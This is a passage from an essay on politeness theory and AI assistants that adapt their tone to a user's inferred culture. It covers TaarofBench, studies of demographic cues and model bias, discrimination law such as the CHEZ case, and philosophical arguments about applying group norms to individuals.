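But a single total cannot set directness and grammatical politeness separately. In Japanese, "The fourth quarter is not included" can end in the plain *fukumarete inai* or the polite *fukumarete imasen*, and both are direct statements. A Japanese assistant can therefore state the error clearly and courteously in the same sentence, which is probably the best thing it could write. A module with a single scale can't easily do this, because making the grammar more polite also makes the content less direct.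 The Virtual Guide partly solves this problem. Dutch has a formal and an informal word for "you", and de Jong and colleagues control the pronoun separately so that the guide doesn't switch between the two as its politeness score changes.

Ide's account also has limits. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on Japanese, Pizziconi (2013) discusses studies in which speakers change their honorifics within one conversation. On a television shopping channel, for instance, an inventor shifted between forms to sound like an eminent scientist at one moment and a salesman at the next. Such speakers use honorifics strategically as well as obeying convention. Yet in another study, people who were teasing each other informally went back to honorifics when they addressed a superior, so Ide seems right that some limits on speakers' choices remain. Pizziconi adds that the strategies in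 Brown and Levinson's model are not difficult to find in Japanese.

Brown and Levinson argue that honorifics began as ways to soften threats and later became part of the grammar. This may explain their origin, but speakers today still have to choose one even when there is no threat to soften. Hasegawa (2014), in *Politeness and honorifics II*, finds three problems in applying the theory to the Japanese system and proposes revising the theory rather than abandoning it.

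Yueguo Gu argued in 1990 that in Chinese, an invitation or offer doesn't normally threaten the hearer's freedom, even if the speaker insists. A host who presses a guest to stay for dinner is being warm. Gu also saw politeness as something society requires, not only a way for people to protect each other's face. Brown and Levinson's theory can accommodate part of this, because it allows cultures to differ in which acts threaten face and how much. A lower R for Chinese invitations would account for the dinner example, but not for a social obligation to invite someone, which applies before the speaker has any threat to weigh.

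Geoffrey Leech, who had his own theory of politeness, argued in *Politeness: Is There an East-West Divide?* (2007) that speakers of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English all give a high value to what belongs to the other person and a low value to what belongs to themselves. The languages differ in how they express this and in how much weight they give to rank, closeness and group membership. Leech later separated politeness that depends only on the relationship between two people, such as *desu*, from politeness that also depends on what one is asking of or offering the other, such as "Could you possibly...?" This distinction preserves much of what is universal in the theory, and it would give a Japanese assistant the two separate controls it needs.

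Goddard, in *Ethnopragmatics*, would reject even a revised universal model because it still describes local ways of speaking from the outside. Goddard has a point about concepts such as *wakimae*, which "face" doesn't translate. But a developer whose system must work in forty languages needs some shared vocabulary, and Leech's seems less likely to distort Japanese than the politeness equation's single sum.

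### Who decides what is polite

Since about 2000, Gino Eelen, Richard Watts, Sara Mills and other linguists have criticised Brown and Levinson, along with many of the pair's earlier critics, for starting with the speaker and treating the politeness of a sentence as something the analyst can determine. These linguists argue that "polite" is a judgement that participants make and often disagree about. Watts points out that people hardly notice behaviour that fits the occasion, so most of what the equation calls politeness may pass as normal. Mills stresses that groups such as the staff of one office develop their own standards.

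One of POLLy's participants remarked that excessively polite sentences can seem sarcastic. If the assistant wrote, "I'm terribly sorry to trouble you, but might you possibly consider checking page 4?", one user might find it considerate and another might feel mocked. D, P and R could be the same for both users. No set of values makes the sentence polite to both, because they interpret the wording differently.

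This is a serious limit on the equation, but a developer can't simply replace it with the critics' view. An assistant has to write its first message before the user can react, so it needs some expectation about what will sound normal. Pizziconi calls it foolish to deny that speakers follow recognised conventions and to suppose that they negotiate everything afresh at each meeting. Brown and Levinson also wanted to explain why similar phrases appear in unrelated languages, and disputes about particular remarks don't refute that explanation. A reasonable compromise is to use the theory for the first message and give more weight to the user's reactions after that. The Virtual Guide adapts after every utterance, but it responds to the user's style, not to whether the user liked the Guide's style.

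### An offer that the hearer should refuse

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." The offer is part of *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness, and the passenger should insist on paying. A visitor could mistakenly thank the driver and leave.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of whether language models know such rules. Its 450 role-play scenarios cover 12 topics, including gifts, compliments, invitations and payment. In 70 per cent of them Persian custom calls for taarof, and in the others it would be out of place. Each scenario gives the setting, the roles and the first speaker's words. The model answers freely, and GPT-4 judges whether the answer meets an expectation drawn from academic and cultural sources. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements in 94 per cent of a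 sample of 50 answers. Thirty-three people also answered 30 of the scenarios.

| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The tested models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The English scores also understate how well these models could handle taarof. When the researchers translated the prompts into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on the scenarios that call for taarof rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points.

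The more lasting result is that a single score for polite wording can miss what people in a culture care about. A standard classifier labelled 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met the Persian expectation. In the typical failures, the model was courteous but accepted an offer at once, thanked someone for a compliment without playing it down, or made a request too directly. The classifier is not Brown and Levinson's equation, so this result doesn't refute them by itself.

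The equation has a similar problem with the taxi. In Walker and colleagues' program, accepting an offer has an R of only 10, while rejecting one has an R of 30, so the program would treat acceptance as nearly harmless and word it directly. If a developer corrected this by setting R for accepting a first offer in Iran to the maximum, W would rise, and the passenger would accept more apologetically, accept with a hint or say nothing. The passenger would still not say "No, please, let me pay," because the equation only determines how to word an act the speaker has already chosen, and taarof often determines which act comes next.

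The concept of face may still help explain the custom. Brown and Levinson list accepting an offer among the acts that threaten the speaker's own face, because it creates a debt. The linguist Sofia Koutlaki describes Persian offers and thanks as acts that enhance face, which suggests that a theory mainly about threats leaves out much of their purpose. But neither idea specifies the sequence of offer, refusal and renewed offer that a program would need.

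Learning from examples worked much better than a scale could. Twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score on taarof scenarios in the test set from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent. Training the model to prefer appropriate answers over inappropriate ones raised it to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score. The trained model's accuracy where taarof is out of place also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything, but it was still wrong in nearly a third of those cases. Native speakers themselves departed from the expected answer in almost a fifth of the cases that called for taarof, so a rule that always applied the published custom would contradict some of them.

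An assistant in Iran might run into difficulty after it has reported the missing quarter. Suppose it offers to correct the total and the user writes, "No, please don't trouble yourself." The user may want the assistant to offer again, or may want to correct the total themselves. No value of W distinguishes these two meanings. TaarofBench covers roles that people play with one another, and it doesn't show whether Iranians extend taarof to software. The assistant could still prepare the corrected total, leave the report unchanged and ask which version should go to the client.

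## How systems guess a user's culture and what a wrong guess does

A rule about Persian offers or Japanese criticism has no effect until the system classifies the user as Iranian or Japanese. Unless it asks the user, it has to rely on a proxy, an observable sign such as a language, location or name. The assistant with the faulty report took "Japan" from an account's region setting.

### Where the label comes from

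| Source of the label | What it records | People it can misplace |
|---|---|---|
| Declared country | Residence, citizenship or the employer's billing address, depending on the form | Migrants, foreign staff, ethnic minorities |
| Interface language | A language the user can read | Second-language speakers, speakers of languages shared by many countries |
| Location | Where a device or company network connects to the internet | Travellers, migrants, remote workers |
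| Name | Usually the parents' choice | Diaspora and mixed families, people whose names are common in several countries |
| Writing style | Habits of language, profession and mood | Second-language speakers, people in unusually blunt or formal professions |

Combining proxies is of limited help because several often fail for the same person. A Brazilian engineer who has just moved to Nagoya may have a Japanese address, a Japanese internet connection and an account paid for by a Japanese employer. All three point to Japan, but they are of little use in predicting how the engineer likes to hear criticism. Any single cultural label is also partly wrong for someone who grew up in two cultures.

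In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave language models 900 popular first names from 30 countries and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Answers to a user named Jun leaned towards Japan in about 20 per cent of cases, China in 10 per cent and the Philippines in 3 per cent. Most answers showed no such leaning, so a name alone often had no visible effect.

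The models did worse when they were allowed only one guess. For 92.5 per cent of the Canadian names, they listed Canada as a possible origin but chose another country as their single guess. The figure was 55 per cent for both Brazil and the United Kingdom and 20 per cent for Italy. There are more than eight Americans for every Canadian, so the United States is a sensible guess for someone called Mark. But a system that always makes the most probable guess will misplace nearly every Canadian called Mark. The same happens to any minority that shares its names or language with a larger group.

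Writing style is weaker evidence of a user's culture than it seems. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked the language model Kimi K2.6 to infer people's backgrounds from 7,481 real conversations with chatbots. On ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always guessing the largest group would have scored 73.2. Of seven characteristics, it beat that strategy only on gender and English proficiency. A model may therefore detect that someone is writing in a second language without being able to identify the person's culture. DyCAC, which treats style as evidence about country, could mistake "Which number is wrong?" for American directness when the user just doesn't know a softer English phrase.

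Models guess a user's culture much better when the clues are clearer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models identified a user's background almost perfectly from one or two cultural cues, but still often failed to adapt their answers. The right adaptation was obvious, since the task concerned only units such as currency and temperature, which each country standardises.

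### How a small labelling error spoils a rule

Suppose 10,000 people use the assistant and 500 of them have a Japanese background. The system correctly labels 90 per cent of those 500 as Japanese, but it also gives that label to 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore labels 450 people who have a Japanese background and 475 who don't, so more than half of the users it labels as Japanese are labelled wrongly.

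Suppose that softened criticism suits 60 per cent of the users with a Japanese background and 40 per cent of the others. If the assistant softens its messages to all 925 users with the label, this suits 270 of those with a Japanese background and 190 of the others. That is 460 people, or 49.7 per cent, which is no better than choosing at random whether to soften each message. With perfect labels, the rule would have suited 60 per cent.

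Labelling errors reduce a rule's accuracy even more when the rule fits the group well. A convention that suits 90 per cent of the group and 10 per cent of outsiders would suit only about 49 per cent of the people with this label.

The 5 per cent error causes most of the wrong guesses because there are 19 times as many people outside the group as in it. If that error fell to 1 per cent, the convention would suit 76 per cent of the people given the label. A developer who knows only that a classifier is "90 per cent accurate" cannot tell which of these results to expect.

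### What models do with an identity cue

A language model can react to a user's identity even if nobody has written a rule about it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent chatbots of the time about 120,000 artificial requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something associated with a group, and some gave no sign of it.

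GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5 per cent Black when a request gave no sign of the user's race. The researchers then asked the model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. For Black users, the average was 35.6 per cent when the answer was yes and 15.9 per cent when it was no. The "no" answers were therefore unreliable, although the effect was much smaller in those cases. Stating one's race had the strongest effect, mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little effect.

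Some users welcome this personalisation. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants the answer to change, while one who mentions volunteering for a community group may not. But even users who wanted personalised advice got narrow recommendations. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8 per cent of the Black population of the cities concerned.

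More recent experiments suggest that models often react more to the form of a cue than to the group it is meant to signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test GPT-5.2 and two smaller models on health, salary and legal questions. The researchers signalled that a user was Black or white through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers.

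The shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but shifts for the same group correlated at only 0.66 across different types of cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. A developer who tested a system only with names could therefore declare it fair and miss a difference that appears with dialect.

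*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue across seven models and 10.5 million responses. Average answers were similar across cues, but the differences between groups changed, and explicit labels produced more bias than subtler cues. A norm module that reads a region setting and writes "the user is Japanese" into the prompt therefore turns a faint clue into an explicit label, which is likely to bias the model more.

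Some of the evidence is reassuring. Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose study supplied the conversations given to Kimi, also placed real conversations before questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics. Among the statistically significant differences, the largest salary gap between groups was $571 a year, and in the other areas the most distinct groups received different answers to at most 2.5 questions in 50. Recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, mostly because of what people had been talking about. The study tested only three fairly small open models on this task, so larger commercial systems may behave differently. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that models routinely detect a user's ethnicity from ordinary conversation and discriminate heavily on that basis.

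Detecting users' identities more accurately wouldn't solve the problem of deciding when identity is relevant. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, those that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalise less when users asked for it. Stating the speaker's gender or age increased both stereotyping and personalisation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that models infer users' characteristics unreliably and then treat too many of them as relevant. An assistant could therefore correctly identify a user as Japanese and still let that affect its answer to a question about spreadsheet formulas.

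A system can treat people of mixed background differently depending on which part of their identity it detects. In *Name of Thrones*, models assigned higher status to East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, if they used Western first names.

### How models flatten a group

A developer without a table of norms might ask a language model how a Japanese user would react to a blunt correction. The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the model can portray Japanese people, including how much they differ from one another.

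Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities in the United States. The models gave a narrower range of answers than the members of each group did. For some identities, they also sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The researchers argue that training rewards the most probable text, which discourages variety, and that much of the text about a group comes from people outside it.

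Newer models still produce less variety than people do. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), every simulated group of writers produced less varied metaphors than every human group, even when the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having the models write in the participants' own languages narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures.

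Flattening is worse for some groups than for others. Five models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) described Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas with more stereotyped wording and less variety than personas from other ethnic groups. In *SimBench* (2025), models predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of the general population. The loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 for those defined by gender. The benchmark used the questions on which groups differ most, so the loss is probably smaller on typical questions.

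Flattening, in which a model nearly always gives a group's majority answer, makes a cultural rule look safer to apply than it is. If 60 per cent of a group would welcome softened criticism, flattening could make that preference look almost universal.

### When a user disagrees with the norm

*Whose Norms?*, published in June 2026, introduced a framework called PACT to test what happens when a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Each scenario offers a choice between the two. For example, a guest at a family meal in India can eat with the right hand, as is customary, or with whichever hand is convenient.

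The researchers recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States and collected 4,098 judgements on 63 scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The scenarios took place in the participant's own country, a nearby one or a distant one. Agreement is the share of participants who chose the more popular option:

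| Setting | Would follow the norm themselves | Considered following it appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

Participants agreed least about their own culture. Familiarity may help people see exceptions that outsiders miss. The study's design probably contributed too, because the instructions told participants which option followed the local custom, and someone who knew nothing about a distant country could accept that. Even 80 per cent may overstate agreement about their own culture, because the more popular of two options always gets at least half of the answers, and chance increases its share when few people judge each scenario.

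People's behaviour can also differ sharply from what they consider proper. In one Brazilian scenario, a guest is offered coffee late in the day. Eighty per cent of the Brazilian participants said accepting it was appropriate, but only 20 per cent would have accepted it themselves. A module that learned this norm correctly would still give most of them advice they wouldn't follow.

The researchers also tested five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini on a much larger set of scenarios. In the part drawn from Wikipedia, Mistral put the preference ahead of the norm in 0.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 34 per cent, with the other models in between. The choice of model affected the results more than the country did, and far more than age or gender. Switching models may therefore change how strictly an assistant enforces every norm, even if the developer leaves the rules unchanged.

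Models were least likely to allow a preference when both people in the scenario came from the same country, whereas human participants were most willing to depart from the norm in their own country. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios, but it suggests that models apply a custom to locals more strictly than locals apply it to themselves.

On the human study's scenarios, models often picked the majority's answer but rarely identified which questions divided people. The highest correlation between human and model uncertainty was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Prompting a model to answer as someone from the participant's country improved the match for some models and worsened it for others. A norm module that must decide when to let a user depart from custom has to identify which customs are disputed. Most of the models tested are small, and stronger ones may do better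 at this.

### Tone, service and the law

A wrong guess about tone usually does little harm. If the assistant apologises too much before reporting the missing quarter, the user may find it tiresome and can say so. A wrong guess that changes the service, price or information the user gets is more serious, especially because the user may never discover it. For example, if the assistant doesn't mention that the total is wrong, a user who hasn't noticed the error can't complain about the omission.

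When a system infers a user's culture from hints instead of being told it, its replies to different users can differ in information as well as tone. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models gave fewer factual answers to users whose biographies suggested weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. A developer can check for this by removing the courtesies from the replies to two users and comparing the facts, prices and offers of help.

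Discrimination law mostly concerns jobs, housing, credit and access to goods and services, so a slightly more formal greeting is unlikely to support a claim, although demeaning language can amount to harassment. Legal exposure also depends on whether the system uses national origin or nationality. National origin is where a person or their ancestors came from, while nationality, in the sense of citizenship, is a legal status that states use to decide who may enter, stay and vote. Many laws treat the two differently because legislators have wanted to ban discrimination by ancestry but keep using citizenship.

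Several U.S. federal laws ban discrimination by national origin, including in employment, housing and credit. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that the ban in employment law doesn't cover citizenship as such, but that an employer cannot use a citizenship rule to disguise discrimination by national origin. A separate immigration law bans some discrimination by citizenship in hiring.

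The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in areas including employment and services, but it doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality. Other EU rules protect EU citizens against nationality discrimination. A 2018 regulation on geo-blocking in many cases stops traders from giving customers different terms because of their nationality or place of residence. An assistant that changed a price according to the user's location could breach that regulation without guessing the user's ethnicity.

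Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Treating someone worse because of any of these is usually unlawful, even if the guess about the person is wrong. The Act has exceptions, such as for treatment that other legislation requires.

Avoiding any mention of ethnicity doesn't protect a developer, as the EU's Court of Justice made clear in its 2015 *CHEZ* judgment. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

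The court held that the directive could protect Nikolova because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. If the company had chosen the high meters because of the ethnicity of most residents, the practice was direct discrimination. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination unless the company showed that no less restrictive measure would work and that the harm to residents was not excessive. The court stressed that the practice was offensive and stigmatising because it applied to everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with a meter. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

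A system that treats a postcode or a language setting as a sign of ethnicity does something similar to the electricity company in *CHEZ*, and people it mislabels may be able to complain too. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the same court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. A developer who combines name, language and neighbourhood to improve a guess may therefore come closer to what the directive prohibits. *CHEZ* concerned access to a meter, so it doesn't settle whether softer wording counts as worse treatment. A claim would be much easier if users labelled Japanese received only hints about their errors while everyone else received corrections.

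## Whether a fact about a group can justify a rule for its members

An assistant can classify a user correctly, rely on an accurate finding about the user's group and still have no good reason to treat that user differently. The rule that softens criticism for users in Japan depends on this inference:

1. People in Japan tend to word criticism indirectly.
2. This user is from Japan.
3. So the assistant should word its criticism of this user indirectly.

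The first two lines are statements of fact, but the third is about what the assistant ought to do. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. The inference also assumes that people want a machine to speak to them the way they speak to others. Someone who is careful with colleagues' feelings may be happy to get blunt corrections from software.

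### Three candidates for the missing premise

The step from a fact about a group to a rule for its members is easy to miss because the same sentence can express either one. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) discusses Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose staff refused in 1965 to serve anyone who looked queer. A manager who said "queer youth are rowdy" could have meant that most of them are, that typical ones are, or that "real" ones are. "Japanese people are indirect" has the same three readings, and the last one sets a standard for being properly Japanese. A developer who puts that sentence in a prompt may mean it as a statistic but end up enforcing that standard.

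One possible missing premise is that we should treat people according to their group's customs. But "custom" can mean a descriptive norm, which is what people commonly do, or an injunctive norm, which is what they think one ought to do. In the example of the late cup of coffee in Brazil, most participants thought it proper to accept the coffee, but few would have accepted it. An injunctive norm seems closer to the "should" in the conclusion, but it is still a fact about opinion. Even if most people in a town think a wife shouldn't correct her husband in public, it doesn't follow that an assistant should help enforce this.

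A better candidate is the principle that the assistant should treat users as they would probably wish. This explains why culture matters when choosing a tone. But a fact about the group is then only evidence of what the person wants, and for values that evidence is usually weak. Under this principle, the assistant should also stop softening its criticism as soon as the user asks for plain wording. The principle can therefore justify a first guess, but not a hard-coded rule. It also needs a limit, because even if a user would rather not hear about the missing quarter, their client still needs the right total.

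Developers might instead appeal to smooth interaction, as Dewey's could have done, but they would have to specify whose comfort counts and who bears the burden. Beeghly asks us to imagine that Dewey's queer customers really were rowdier and were scaring away quieter ones. Turning them all away might have made lunch more peaceful, but it would still have been unfair to those who had done nothing wrong. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out more than 1,500 flyers during the protest, and on Beeghly's reading it wanted staff to judge customers by their behaviour.

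### What conventions can justify

Some facts about a group give reasons for action. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), uses the example of spitting in someone's direction. Because spitting conventionally shows contempt, it predictably hurts the other person, and anyone who takes that person seriously has a reason not to do it. Without the convention, there would be no reason to avoid it. Eidelson calls such disrespect convention-dependent. Murder, by contrast, shows disrespect for a person whatever the local conventions are.

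The premise that one shouldn't insult people without a good reason, which hardly anyone rejects, bridges Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Whether an act is insulting is partly a question of fact. Ending a Japanese sentence to a client with the plain *da* can sound rude regardless of what the writer meant, so an assistant has a reason to write *desu*.

This defence works for facts about what a phrase or gesture signals, but not for other things that builders of norm modules call culture, such as country scores. Nobody can work out from Japan's power distance score of 54 whether "The total omits the fourth quarter" would offend a Japanese accountant. Even a real convention is only one reason among others, and the need to send a client the correct total can outweigh it.

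Defenders of cultural rules can also argue that no default is neutral. If a developer deletes the norm module, the assistant still follows somebody's norms. In Japanese, this is obvious because verb endings mark how polite the speaker is being. In English, the assistant still uses either first names or surnames, and either apologises before giving bad news or doesn't. It learned these habits from its training text and from the people who rated its answers. An American company may consider its assistant's style common sense because its staff write the same way.

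This is a sound argument against doing nothing and calling that fairness. But it shows only that developers have to justify whichever default they choose, and it doesn't support Hofstede's scores. One default can also be better than another even if neither is neutral. For example, a user who finds "The total omits the fourth quarter" too brusque can ask for gentler wording, but one who receives only a hint may never learn of the omission.

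### The claim to be treated as an individual

Many people object to cultural rules because they want to be treated as individuals. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of this, which is that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. By this definition, an assistant may use the fact that a user lives in Japan, and may even have to, but it must also consider other relevant information it could easily have known, such as how the user writes.

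Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into a general demand for careful use of evidence. A doctor who misreads a blood test has used evidence badly, but the patient wouldn't normally complain of not being treated as an individual. In Eidelson's own account, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they shape their lives through their choices. Respecting them means giving reasonable weight to available evidence of those choices and leaving room for them to choose differently in future, which doesn't require avoiding statistics.

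On this account, a formal first message does not wrong a user in Japan, but continuing to soften every correction after the user has written "please just tell me what is wrong" does, because the module overrides the user's own choice. More detailed profiling wouldn't fix this, because a module could combine age, profession, city and fifty other signals and still override what the user asked for. The disrespect in such a case is the developer's, since software has no attitude towards its users.

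Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson's account misses part of what people mean, since wrongly imprisoning someone violates their autonomy without obviously ignoring their individuality. They propose treating people as agents in whatever capacity they are acting, which is sometimes as members of a group that can itself act. A company is such a group because it can decide how its staff report errors, whereas "people from Japan" is only a category. Suppose the user's accounting team has agreed to put every error in the first line of a message. The assistant should probably follow that rule when the user writes for the team, even if this user prefers a gentler opening, because the team's agreement gives the rule an authority that a national average lacks.

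Beeghly doubts that failing to treat people as individuals can by itself explain why some stereotyping is wrong. A five-year-old who can't find her mother in a grocery store looks for someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. She treats the person as interchangeable with any other employee, yet she does nothing wrong. Choosing a polite greeting based on a user's region setting is much like the child's guess. To show that a cultural rule is wrong, a critic also has to point to something like harm, contempt or the reinforcement of an unequal relationship.

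### Disagreement inside a culture

A rule for "Japanese users" may also rest on a false idea of what a culture is. Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, likens the idea that every culture has an essence to the idea that all women share one. Narayan argues that this view of culture harms feminist aims and that some forms of cultural relativism depend on it. A developer who wants to respect cultural differences could therefore still build a module that assumes each culture has an essence.

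Replacing "race" with "culture" in a specification doesn't guarantee good intentions or make a rule harmless. McSweeney notes that W. W. M. Eiselen, an intellectual architect of apartheid in South Africa, named culture, not race, as the "true basis of difference". Softening an email is far less serious than apartheid.

A defender can correctly reply that country scores are averages, which allow for any amount of disagreement, but a locale table still applies one row to everybody. Patten (2011) offers a more ambitious reply in *Rethinking Culture*. Critics of multiculturalism had argued that the idea of culture is false and oppressive if it means cultures are uniform, and that nobody can tell cultures apart if they are varied and overlapping. Patten answers that people share a culture when the same institutions and influences have shaped them, even if their beliefs differ.

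Patten's account seems a good way to think about users. Someone who went to school and worked in Japan has almost certainly learned how *desu* and *da* sound to other people, whatever they think about hierarchy. The account therefore supports rules about what a user will recognise much better than it supports rules about what a user values.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin was more concerned with power inside a group. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) argued that defenders of special rights for minority cultures overlook inequality between men and women, especially at home. She wrote that male elites often respond to challenges over women's rights by saying "But this is our culture". A developer who learns a country's norms from etiquette guides and senior managers has a similar problem, since those sources may mostly describe the norms that suit the people at the top.

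Okin's critics accused her of simplifying cultures too. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accepts that feminism and group rights can conflict, but finds Okin's own portraits of minority cultures "monolithic" because they leave out people such as the Asian and Middle Eastern feminists who have argued over liberal ideas since the 1920s. Volpp, in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, objects that setting the two against each other treats minority women as victims of their cultures and hides the ways they act for themselves. Okin still maintained, in *Susan Okin Responds* (1999), that cultural group rights often reinforce existing hierarchies, whereas the special rights women claim don't give powerful women control over weaker ones.

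An assistant shouldn't make a woman's email more deferential just because the average email in her country is, or remove deferential phrases she wrote herself because it assumes she needs rescuing. The person who would have to live with the consequences should decide. This test is imperfect because a culture can teach women to accept a low status, a worry that Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, attributes to Okin. But an assistant that has seen only a few of her emails can't tell whether she prefers to be deferential or is resigned to it, so it has little basis for overruling her.

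### People who change to fit a label

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people, unlike classifying rocks, can change them. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis became better known, more patients showed the symptoms doctors expected, and doctors then revised their description of the condition. Hacking called this a looping effect.

Norm modules could produce a similar loop. If assistants across Japan soften every criticism, new employees may copy the assistants' drafts and conclude that professionals write this way. A later survey would then find an indirect culture that the software had helped create, and the developer would count that finding as support for the rule.

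If a rule shapes how users reply, a developer can't treat those replies as independent evidence for the rule. Giving a small random group of users the plain wording first would help, because the rule would not have shaped their replies. This problem is more immediate than the possibility that an assistant will change a country's habits. It is unclear whether an assistant's tone has that much influence, and people also resist labels, as Hacking recognised. Human customs have always spread by imitation, so a feedback loop between a rule and behaviour is not in itself an objection.

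### Greetings and deference

Japanese business emails commonly open with *osewa ni natte orimasu*, roughly "thank you for your continued support". If an assistant uses this greeting with someone who finds it stuffy, that person loses about a second. Weak evidence is enough to justify a rule that does so little harm when it doesn't suit someone.

A rule about deference is different because it can harm the user. Suppose a junior analyst asks the assistant to draft a note telling a director that the total is wrong. A module that enforces deference to rank might turn the correction into a question, or suggest sending it through the analyst's manager. The director may then miss the error, and the manager may get the credit for finding it. If the module softened a woman's corrections more than a man's, colleagues could also start to take hers less seriously. Some rules of this kind may be illegal,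 but they would be objectionable even where they are legal.

Eidelson's distinction helps explain why. Using the customary greeting doesn't rank anyone, and omitting it is rude only because of a convention. A rule that women must defer to men treats women as inferior, which is disrespectful whatever the convention. Following a convention can itself treat women as inferior, for example where people regard a woman's plain correction of a man as rude. Eidelson suggests that when a valuable practice is disrespectful only because of a convention, it is often better to change the convention than to give up the practice. An assistant that rewrote all such corrections would help preserve the convention.

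Rank is a harder case than gender because offices need somebody to make decisions and junior staff can be promoted. Even so, an assistant can use the polite *-masu* endings with both interns and directors. This is courteous to everyone and doesn't change the content of a correction.

### Building in a disputed theory

Expert disagreement lowers confidence in the first premise of the inference. It also raises a question of legitimacy, because some of the disputes are partly about values. Brown and Levinson make freedom from imposition central to politeness, whereas Gu sees politeness as something society requires of people. A developer who codes Brown and Levinson's politeness equation takes a side on how much individual freedom matters, without asking the users and probably without noticing.

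A theorist's popularity among specialists doesn't settle the matter. Magala (2013), in *Cross Cultural Research*, cites a survey in which 89 of 170 intercultural specialists named Hofstede or the consultant Fons Trompenaars as a source of inspiration. According to the survey report, specialists were also increasingly critical of both.

In *Mirror, mirror on the wall*, Ailon (2008) found value judgements in Hofstede's theory itself. Ailon analysed Hofstede's book *Culture's Consequences* in terms of its own dimensions, as if it were one of the cultures it describes, and uncovered a political subtext that overvalues some societies and devalues others. In a passage that Magala quotes, Ailon concludes that the dimensions form a construction that "reifies a scheme of global hierarchy", meaning they make a ranking of societies look like a fact of nature.

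*Development and Modernity in Hofstede's Culture's Consequences* (Moulettes and Fougère, 2007) argues that the book's 2001 edition divides the world into a modern, mostly "Anglo-Germanic" side and a backward rest. *The absence of women's voices in Hofstede's Cultural Consequences* (Moulettes, 2007) objects that the research treated educated middle-class men as the norm for national culture. This is a particular problem for power distance, which concerns the attitudes of the less powerful.

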